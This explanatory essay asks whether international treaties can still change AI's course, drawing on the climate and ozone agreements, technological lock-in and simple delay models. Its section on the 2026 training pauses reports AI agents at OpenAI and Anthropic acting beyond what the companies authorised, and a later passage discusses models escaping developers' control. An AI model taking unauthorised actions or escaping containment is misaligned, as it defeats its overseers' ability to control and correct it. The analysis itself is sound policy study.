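# Can international agreements still change the course of AI once development has momentum? What climate treaties suggest

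## The question and the treaties behind the comparison

Governments tend to make international agreements about a technology after people have built industries on it. They adopted the first climate treaty in 1992, more than a century into the industrial use of coal and oil, and scholars still argue over how much that treaty and its successors changed. A similar argument has begun about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Meanwhile, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips and data centres. What could a serious agreement between governments still change at this stage?

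One side holds that once a technology has attracted capital, users and competitors, a new agreement can reduce its harm but not change its course. Supporters of this view cite the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, which governments negotiated when the world already depended on fossil fuels.

The other side holds that agreements, especially early ones, can change which lasting end state a technology reaches, or how likely each one is. Supporters cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments turned the chemical industry away from a profitable family of products.

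Both sides accept that technologies acquire momentum, a tendency to keep their course because of the capital, knowledge, interests and rivalries already built around them. They disagree about what a treaty can do against it. David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, and it is known as the Collingridge dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) summarises it: people can still steer a technology in its early stages but do not yet understand its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that changing it is difficult, costly and disruptive. Taken strictly, the dilemma means there is never a good time to act. The climate and ozone treaties are a way to check whether that is too pessimistic.

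### The climate and ozone treaties

The comparison draws on two groups of treaties, one on the ozone layer and one on the climate. Each group begins with a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The dates and membership given below for the climate treaties come from three pages by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, *The Kyoto Protocol* and *The Paris Agreement*.

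| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | March 1985 | September 1988 | 198 | Cooperate on research and share information |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | September 1987 | January 1989 | 198 | Cut, and later end, the production and consumption of listed chemicals |
| UN climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 198 | Adopt climate policies and report on emissions |
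| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 192 | For industrialised countries, keep emissions within a fixed limit |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 194 | Submit a national pledge every five years and report on it |

The climate treaties have long membership lists, but what members must do varies widely. The 1992 convention has the broadest aim of these treaties and the lightest duties. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate, and it requires every party to develop climate policies and report on them. Industrialised countries also took on the goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the international lawyer Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement* that this goal was non-binding.

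Kyoto turned goals into legal limits. Thirty-seven industrialised countries and the European Union accepted individual emission targets that together amounted to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. They could trade emission permits with one another, and a compliance system with an enforcement branch backed the targets. Developing countries took on no new commitments, so most of Kyoto's 192 parties never had a limit. The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Kyoto was therefore a partial agreement, one that leaves out important actors or activities. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

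Paris reversed this method by having each country write its own plan for its emissions, formally a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and here called a national pledge. Bodansky places the agreement midway between Kyoto and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political deal with no legal force. Parties to Paris have a legal duty to submit a pledge every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, and account for the results, but no legal duty to meet it. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but Bodansky classes this as an expectation rather than an obligation. The pressure comes from publicity, since countries report on their progress, experts and other governments review the reports, and every five years the parties assess their collective progress.

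Countries can also leave easily. The United States ceased to be a party to Paris on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The Independent's *US officially withdraws from Paris Agreement setting 'disturbing precedent'* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the other countries outside the agreement. The United States has since given notice that it will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It was the first industrialised nation to ratify that convention.

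The ozone treaties have a much narrower scope. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. When they drift into the upper atmosphere, they break down ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention required members to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information, but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Its first version required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. Later revisions covered more chemicals and turned the cuts into a complete phase-out.

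An ozone treaty belongs in a comparison about climate because the gases it bans also warm the planet. Weight for weight, the main CFCs trap thousands of times as much heat over a century as carbon dioxide does. The drafters of the 1992 climate convention knew this and excluded the greenhouse gases that Montreal already controls from its commitments. In 2016 the Montreal parties also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do almost no damage to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The two treaty families therefore regulate different sources of the same warming. According to the UNFCCC, the climate convention also took some wording from Montreal, on the principle that states must act for human safety even while the science is uncertain.

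### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Making that file takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models.

The compute comes from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, produces. Developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips inside a data centre, and the largest such sites draw as much electricity as a city. Developers can also rent computing by the hour from cloud companies, which matters for anyone trying to restrict access. When the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's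 access to advanced chips in November 2026, it included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This can take weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. These later stages turn a predictor of text into something that follows instructions and carries out long tasks.

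After testing, the company decides how to release the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it change the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify and no one can recall.

The few organisations that train such models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China. They are companies, so a treaty between governments would apply to them only through national law, much as the Montreal Protocol applied to chemical manufacturers.

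An agreement could apply at any of these stages. Governments could restrict the sale of chips, set a compute cap (an agreed limit on the compute used to train a model), require tests before release, or forbid publishing certain parameters. Much of the research on AI treaties focuses on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers.

### What an analogy between treaties can show

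Nuclear weapons are the other precedent that writers on AI cite most often, and scholars have had longer to find where comparisons with them fail. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Most of the difficulties described in that review also apply to comparisons between AI and treaties about gases.

The safest use of a precedent is to refute a claim that something never happens, because one case is enough. The Montreal Protocol, for example, refutes the claim that states never force an established industry to abandon its product. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* uses the climate record in a similar way, as evidence that competing states can still agree on matters important to them. The inference is sound but limited, since the same article grants that China and the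 United States may have less political will to restrain themselves over AI than over emissions.

Precedents can also suggest what success depends on. Grey and Segerie trace Montreal's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, alternatives that companies could identify, and economic arrangements that made joining attractive to developing countries. Nuclear history suggests different conditions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. These are useful hypotheses, but only hypotheses, because a successful treaty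 has many features and nobody can tell from one success which of them caused it.

We cannot estimate a probability of success from the treaty record. Suppose that ozone counts as a success and climate as a failure, though both verdicts are open to dispute, and that the two were drawn at random from all possible treaties on established technologies. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would then have a 95 per cent range for the true rate of about 9 to 91 per cent, which is close to knowing nothing. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample is not random; people remember these treaties because they were important. Counting each treaty separately doesn't help much, because the treaties are not independent of one another. The climate negotiators borrowed from Montreal and then designed Paris partly in reaction to Kyoto.

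Hatz's review lists further problems. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so every claim that Kyoto or Montreal "worked" rests on an estimate. The surviving record may be biased. The domains also differ. Like uranium, chips are a scarce physical input, but they give off no radiation that would help an inspector find them, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a model's parameters. Grey and Segerie similarly write that, compared with climate, AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors, and has more immediate consequences for competition.

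Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy. Many authors use it to borrow concepts, collect warnings or make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires the two fields to be alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss every comparison because AI is different. But the review included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it can show how people use the analogy but not how often the lessons are right. The defence is also weaker for forecasts than for concepts and warnings, and judging whether a late agreement on AI would change anything requires some forecasting.

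Timing also makes the comparison difficult. Hatz observes that researchers once naturally compared AI with the early years of nuclear research but have more recently turned to the later years of inspections and arms control, and that the most relevant analogy may change faster than they can study it. The climate treaties were slow, with nearly thirteen years between the adoption of the 1992 convention and the day Kyoto's limits took legal force. ChatGPT, which brought this kind of AI to a mass public, appeared only in November 2022.

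## What development momentum is

Coal and oil companies had more than a century to build pipelines and gain customers and political allies before governments adopted a climate treaty. The AI industry in its present form is about four years old. Whether its shorter history makes AI easier to redirect depends on what makes a technology's course hard to change.

A technology's momentum is how hard it is to change its course, which is different from how fast its use is growing. A country's coal use can shrink for years while its last plants remain very hard to close, and a popular gadget can double its sales every year and then vanish. Momentum arises through path dependence, a process in which early events strongly affect which outcomes remain possible later and how hard they are to reach. It can lead to lock-in, the state in which leaving the present path would require more than any single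 actor is willing to give up.

The historian Thomas P. Hughes introduced technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia by reacting hydrogen at very high pressure. Wartime demand for explosives led the firm to expand its plants and its staff of specialists, and when peace came it looked for new work for them. It used similar methods to make methanol in the 1920s and then, as part of the conglomerate IG Farben, to make petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap imported oil, and in 1933 the company accepted a price guarantee from the new Nazi government. At each stage, the equipment and skills already in place made another step in the same direction look sensible, so the firm didn't need a master plan to keep going.

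Hughes later turned the case into a general theory. People have a good deal of control over a young technology, but as it grows into a large system of machines, firms and habits, it increasingly shapes what they can do. He did not think the process was irresistible, and some large systems have stopped growing. American utilities, for example, ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, although the industry had capital, engineers and government support. Costs had risen, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public. Most of the reactors already running stayed open, however. Dismantling what already exists is usually harder than stopping a technology's growth.

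The same shift over time produces the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators lack information early on and power later. Collingridge's remedy, which gets less attention, was to develop technologies in small steps, spread decisions among many bodies, and prefer designs that people can still change after discovering a mistake. He did not want governments to forbid every new technology until someone proved it safe. On this view, developers and governments partly choose how much momentum they create. An AI company makes such a choice when it decides whether to keep a model on its own servers or publish the parameters.

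### Where momentum comes from

Momentum has at least five sources, and they call for different remedies.

Sunk capital is money already spent on equipment that has no equally good use elsewhere. Suppose a new coal plant produces electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 covers construction and $30 covers fuel and staff. A wind farm with a total cost of $45 per megawatt-hour would undercut a new coal plant but not an existing one, whose owner has already spent the construction money and gains by selling at any price above $30. This source of momentum fades as the equipment wears out.

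Increasing returns arise when each additional user makes a technology cheaper or more useful for the next one. This happens because manufacturers learn from experience or because users benefit from being compatible with each other. The encyclopedia entry *Path dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. Time does not weaken this kind of advantage, because continued use adds to it.

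Organised interests are the companies, workers, customers and officials that depend on a technology and defend it. Gregory Unruh, who coined the term "carbon lock-in" in a 1999 doctoral thesis, described how they accumulate around fossil fuels. Machines such as power stations and cars become parts of larger networks. Governments step in to make these networks safe and available to everyone, and in doing so build laws and agencies around the technology. People choose homes and jobs that depend on cheap driving. Unruh used this account to explain why low-carbon technologies that already saved money were spreading so slowly.

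Knowledge is another source of momentum because nobody can take it back. Closing a factory does not erase the method it used, and chemists still know how to make CFCs. This kind of momentum is permanent, but it only makes resuming an activity possible, not certain.

The last source of momentum is fear of rivals. A company or a state may continue only because it expects the others to continue. A later section treats this problem as a game. Anthropic, for instance, has always warned in its safety policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. This fear can fade much faster than a power plant wears out if each side has good reason to believe the others will stop.

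### A worked example of lock-in

Increasing returns are the hardest of these to picture without numbers. The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of them and set out its first version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one after another, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep what they have chosen. Suppose half of them prefer A by 2 units of value and the other half prefer B by 2 units. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for everyone who chooses later. People from the two groups arrive in random order.

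At first everyone follows their own taste. If several A-lovers happen to arrive in a row, A moves ahead. When A leads by 2 adopters, a B-lover finds the two technologies equally good, and we assume they still pick B. When A leads by 3, a B-lover gains 3 units from A's popularity and gives up only 2 in taste, so they pick A. From then on everyone picks A. With these numbers the market locks in after nine adopters on average, and A and B have the same chance of winning at the start.

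Now suppose a government prefers B. It can pay newcomers to choose B, but how much it must pay depends on how long it has waited.

| A's lead in adopters | Subsidy that wins one B-lover back | Average total cost of cutting the lead to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | None | None |
| 3 | Just over 1 | About 3 |
| 10 | Just over 8 | About 52 |
| 20 | Just over 18 | About 207 |

The subsidy for one B-lover is the lead minus 2. Reopening the contest costs much more because the government also has to pay A-lovers; otherwise each A-lover who arrives adds 1 to the lead and cancels out a B-lover's switch. An A-lover costs just over the lead plus 2, so the average newcomer costs about as much as the lead itself. Each newcomer who switches reduces the lead by 1, so the total cost rises roughly with the square of the lead, even though the subsidy for any one newcomer rises only one for one with it.

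In this model, changing course late is expensive but always possible. Arthur concluded that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technology, that large ones can swing the market so far that they drive out the dominant one, and that timing becomes decisive. Both that paper and the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), also find that the winner need not be the more efficient technology.

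Coordination can sometimes replace the subsidy. Arthur's simplest case is which side of the road people drive on. Small inducements to individual drivers would achieve little, since nobody wants to be the first to switch. But a government can move everyone together, as Sweden did when it switched from driving on the left to the right on one morning in September 1967. This is the main reason to think that an agreement might succeed where a modest tax or subsidy would not, at least when people do not much mind which option they end up with.

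The model assumes that adopters cannot wait and do not try to guess what others will do, although the 1989 article found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. Unlike in AI, nobody in the model owns a technology or sets its price strategically. The two technologies can also share the market if the gains from wider use level off. The biggest difficulty in applying the model to AI is that it requires a competing technology, B. Wind and solar power do much the same job as coal, but frontier AI has no established substitute that does the same work without the same risks. The alternative may therefore have to be a slower or more restricted version of A.

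### Power plants and AI chips

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimates how much carbon dioxide the world's fossil-burning equipment, as it stood in 2018, would emit if its owners ran it as they had in the past. The total was about 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity. That was more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes that the study gave as the remaining budget for an even or better chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Power plants then planned or under construction would have added about 188 billion tonnes.

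"Committed" is slightly misleading, though, because the estimate for existing equipment is a forecast of how its owners will behave. It ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how intensively they use the equipment. Governments can change this by closing plants early, but then somebody loses the capital already invested in them.

AI now has sunk capital on a comparable scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the year as a whole. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Besides frontier AI, these totals cover ordinary cloud services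 and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

Much of the equipment will not last long. A coal plant commonly runs for about 40 years, whereas cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and a chip may fall behind newer designs before it breaks. If equipment ages are evenly spread, owners replace 2.5 per cent of 40-year plants each year but 20 per cent of chips with a five-year life. A rule that applied only to new equipment would therefore reach a quarter of the power plants after ten years and all of the chips after five. The real AI fleet is younger than in this example because spending has grown so fast, which delays the first retirements but does not lengthen the replacement cycle.

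AI chips are also less tied to one use than coal plants are. A coal plant can't generate power without burning coal, but the same chips can train a larger model, serve existing customers or run scientific simulations. If a government limited the training of new models, chip owners could still sell computing time for other uses, though perhaps at a lower price.

Fast turnover therefore weakens lock-in from sunk capital, but it does much less to weaken lock-in from increasing returns. In Arthur's model, adopters choose only when their old equipment wears out, and once technology A is far enough ahead, they choose it every time. Frequent replacement gives buyers more chances to switch without giving them a new reason to do so.

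Contracts can also outlast the chips. The newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026), citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that the company has contracted to spend $518 billion on infrastructure in the coming years. At least $110 billion of this goes to Amazon by April 2036 and at least $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033. Both suppliers are also investors in Anthropic and sell its models to their business customers, so they would lose in several ways if Anthropic slowed down.

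Revenue has grown quickly enough to give many other people a stake. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). In October OpenAI told potential investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. The companies' figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's is a projection from a shorter period and the two count some sales through partners differently. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so they can cut back more easily than if they had bought a plant.

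Part of the return on an AI model is labour, because developers use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A better model can therefore make its successor cheaper to build. Coal mining once had a similar feedback loop, when mine owners used coal-burning steam engines to pump water out of their mines. The loop could become much stronger in AI if models took over most of the research. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this has gone, because the developers themselves do most of the measuring.

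AI's momentum has a weakness that coal's lacks: it depends on large amounts of new money. A finished power plant earns enough to cover its fuel, but each generation of frontier models has so far needed more investment than the last. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies that the cloud companies will spend about $163 billion more than they bring in, and LaC News24 reports that five large technology firms issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. In October the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large American companies, fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, and OpenAI reportedly cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

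Most of Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was an accounting effect of its rising valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million. Despite investors' doubts, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A financial crash could probably slow AI faster than it could slow coal, but none had occurred by the end of November.

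Knowledge, by contrast, makes momentum easier to sustain. A coal plant needs fuel every day, whereas the parameters of an open-weight model never wear out and cost almost nothing to copy. Published training methods also help newcomers repeat what earlier developers paid to discover. But building a much more capable model from a published one still takes a great deal of compute, and so depends on chips, which do wear out.

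### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two frontier developers stopped some of their own training after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond what the companies had authorised. These decisions are a small test of how strong this momentum is.

OpenAI was the first to pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, according to the company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Some work on Astra, the company's newest model line, continued because it already met the stricter security rules. OpenAI kept a significant number of other tasks on hold until it had moved them to better-protected systems.

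Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September, the second leading developer to do so (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By the time Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for staff review or an updated monitoring system.

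Later in September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training of its most capable models after another containment failure. During the pause it tightened security and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It restarted RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

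These events count against the strongest claims about momentum. A frontier developer can stop important work at short notice, and both companies did so without waiting for a treaty, despite any fear of rivals. But *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that neither company was fully pausing, since Anthropic had just released a new model, Fable 5.1, and OpenAI was about to release Astra. The commentary adds, fairly, that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before, so holding it back would have made little sense unless new problems had appeared.

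Spending and revenue did not slow down either. The pauses fell mostly in the third quarter, when Fitzgerald counted record capital spending and Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. This is limited evidence of momentum, because a stop of a few weeks would hardly show up in such figures even if the momentum were weak. Companies order chips and buildings far in advance, and the four firms in Fitzgerald's count are not the two that paused.

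"Interruption" seems the right word, because both companies stopped to repair their safeguards and then resumed the same kind of training. A cancelled training run, withdrawn chip orders or a pause with no planned end, for example, would be evidence of a change of course. Some of the repairs may last, such as closer monitoring and OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, but they change the conditions of training more than what the company is trying to build.

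The pauses are also weak evidence of how hard it would be for every developer to stop together. A company that stops alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors, a risk that would largely disappear if the competitors stopped too. In that respect, pausing alone is harder. But these pauses were too short and too narrow for competitors to gain much, so we can't infer from them how a company would behave once the losses became serious.

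Anthropic may be the first to find out, since it now has public shareholders. After the November listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to resist business pressure and to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the votes to keep that promise, since they collectively hold a special share carrying 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to *The AI Landscape*. No pause has yet cost investors enough to show whether the founders would use those votes.

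## The difference between shaping an outcome and reducing its harm

After the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went back to training the same kind of models with better safeguards. One observer might conclude that the pauses changed nothing, because the companies are still heading in the same direction. Another might think they changed something important, because a better safeguard could one day prevent a disaster. They may agree about every fact and differ only in what they count as a change, which is also a common problem in arguments about treaties.

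Reducing harm means limiting the damage while the overall course stays the same. Shaping an outcome means changing which lasting end state the world reaches, or how likely each one is. Seat belts reduced the harm of driving by preventing deaths in crashes, but cities still depend on cars. A city that built its suburbs around railway stations instead of motorways shaped an outcome, because its residents still travel differently generations later.

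Shaping an outcome is not always better than reducing its harm. An agreement can change an outcome for the worse, and reducing harm can do more good. Seat belts, for example, have saved more lives than most attempts to redesign a city.

### Lasting and not inevitable

Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future have more exact terms for this distinction. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) calls the rough course of the world's future its development trajectory, which he pictures as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and other important things over time. A good deed can have an immediate benefit, such as curing a child's blindness. It can also speed up development, so that the world moves along the same graphs sooner, or cause a trajectory change, which alters the graphs themselves.

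An invention can transform daily life and still fail this test. If Thomas Edison had not invented a light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so in Beckstead's terms he mostly sped up development. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it became hard to change once it was in place. Beckstead connects trajectory changes with path dependence, but he is interested in effects that last far longer than the usual examples, potentially for millions of years. A treaty would be important even if it changed only the next century.

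*Past and future trajectory changes* turns the idea into a test: the effects must last extremely long, matter morally, and not be something that would have happened anyway a bit later. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give similar ideas a mathematical form. They start with some state of affairs and an event that makes it last longer. Persistence is how long the state lasts in total. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event. Significance is the average value of each extra year. The value that the event adds is then

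significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a treaty ends the use of a harmful chemical today and the world stays free of it for 100 years. Without the treaty, manufacturers would have abandoned the chemical ten years later, so 90 of those years would have been clean anyway. Persistence is 100 years, but contingency is only 0.1, because 10 of the 100 clean years depend on the treaty. If each clean year is worth 5 units, the treaty adds 5 × 100 × 0.1 = 50 units, the value of the ten extra years. If manufacturers would never have abandoned the chemical, contingency would be 1 and the treaty would add 500 units.

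An agreement therefore shapes an outcome only when its effect is both lasting and contingent. The treaty in the example would look equally successful in both versions, since the chemical disappears on the same day and never returns. A contingent effect that doesn't last isn't enough either. A ban on fireworks for one evening may be the only reason for a quiet night, but its effect is over by morning.

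Contingency is usually harder to establish than persistence because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, warns that many apparently permanent improvements may fail this test because someone would have made the same discovery or reform later. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes it more easily because such a catastrophe would, by definition, destroy humanity's potential irreversibly or nearly so.

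### Cumulative harm and threshold harm

The effect of a small step depends on how the harm builds up. The harm from carbon dioxide is cumulative because much of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and each year's emissions add to the warming from earlier ones. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's account of the 2026 *Emissions Gap Report* by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

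By the same ratio, avoiding 20 billion tonnes, about six months of emissions, would lower the peak by about 0.01°C. Nobody could feel the difference, but the reduction would still be worthwhile, and so would avoiding the next 20 billion tonnes. This holds even after the world misses a target. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Fortune (2026) that the 1.5°C limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still means less damage.

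The calculation only works if the emissions never happen. If a treaty keeps an oilfield closed for ten years and companies then extract all the oil, peak warming may come later but will be about as high. Reversing the warming afterwards is also difficult. According to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, from the research institute IIASA, people would have to remove and permanently store about five years' worth of current carbon dioxide emissions to reverse each 0.1°C.

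Whether a treaty shapes an outcome or reduces its harm can depend on how we classify outcomes. Suppose a treaty lowers peak warming by 0.1°C, and that this effect lasts for centuries and would not have come about otherwise. The treaty has changed the outcome if we classify futures by their temperature, but if we classify them by whether the world runs on fossil fuels, it has only reduced the damage.

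The broader categories are more useful for comparing treaties. If every avoided tonne of emissions counted as shaping the outcome, almost any climate policy would qualify. But describing a treaty's effect as harm reduction does not make the benefit smaller or shorter, and that benefit may include centuries of cooler summers.

Threshold harm is different because most of the damage occurs only once a limit is crossed. A town behind a flood wall stays dry until the river rises above the wall. Lowering the water by ten centimetres may prevent the flood or make no difference, depending on how high the river would have risen.

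Some of the harms people fear from AI have this form. A model that could escape its developers' control might do little damage if adequate safeguards were already in place, but irreversible damage if they were not. This is one reason Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give society more time to prepare. Other AI harms, such as fraud, are closer to cumulative, since each case prevented means one fewer victim.

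### A one-year delay in numbers

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how a delay can affect threshold harm. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in year 4, and adequate safeguards are equally likely to take any length of time from 2 to 8 years to develop. Two of the six years in that range come before the capability arrives, so the chance of having safeguards ready in time is one third.

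If an agreement delays the capability until year 5 while safety work continues at its normal pace, the chance of being ready rises to 3/6, or one half.

The extra year matters only if the safeguards take between four and five years, which has a probability of one in six. If they take three years, they would be ready without the delay, and if they take seven, they would still come too late. The delay will probably change nothing, but it is very valuable because it raises the probability of a safe end state by about 17 percentage points. That increase means the delay shapes the outcome even if development later resumes exactly as before.

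We can also work out its contingency. If a safe state would last equally long no matter when it began, the delay raises the state's expected duration from one third to one half of that length. The increase of one sixth is a third of the new expected duration, so the contingency is one third.

The same delay could make no difference at another time. If the capability were due in year 1, moving it to year 2 would leave the chance of being ready at zero, because nobody can finish the safeguards before year 2. If it were due after year 8, the safeguards would certainly be ready without a delay. An agreement can therefore come too early as well as too late, though in practice nobody would know the exact dates.

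The example so far assumes that delaying the dangerous capability does not delay the safeguards, which may be too optimistic. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that safety researchers can make only moderate progress until they have the system that will ultimately matter. Before then, they have to rely on theory and less capable models. An agreement that holds back the most capable models could also hold back safety research, and funding for it might fall if the danger seemed less urgent.

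Suppose, then, that the agreement slows safety work throughout the five years before the capability arrives.

| Pace of safety work | Progress by year 5, in years of normal work | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 50% |
| 10% slower | 4.5 | 42% |
| 20% slower | 4 | 33% |
| 30% slower | 3.5 | 25% |

A 20 per cent slowdown cancels the benefit, because five years of slower work achieve no more than four normal years. A greater slowdown leaves people worse prepared than no agreement would. This is one way a pause could do more harm than good, a danger Bostrom also warns about. The loss is smaller if the slowdown affects only the added year. Working at half pace that year would still raise the chance of being ready to 42 per cent, and even if all work stopped that year, the chance would not fall below one third.

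An agreement's design therefore matters as well as the length of the delay. An agreement that limits new training but lets safety researchers study existing models should lose less of the benefit than one that restricts both.

For many settings of his model, Bostrom prefers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months once researchers have the real system, then perhaps a year of fast progress before returns diminish. In the example, a one-year pause after year 4, with safety work going twice as fast, would raise the chance of readiness to two thirds. But this works only if the system does no serious harm while its developers hold it back. In 2026, agents went beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic had authorised, which makes that a risky assumption.

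Waiting also does harm if the technology would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that such systems could defend people against other threats, including bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

With these losses included, in Bostrom's model an early launch is best when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest worthwhile delays occur at intermediate rates of progress. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice is never to launch.

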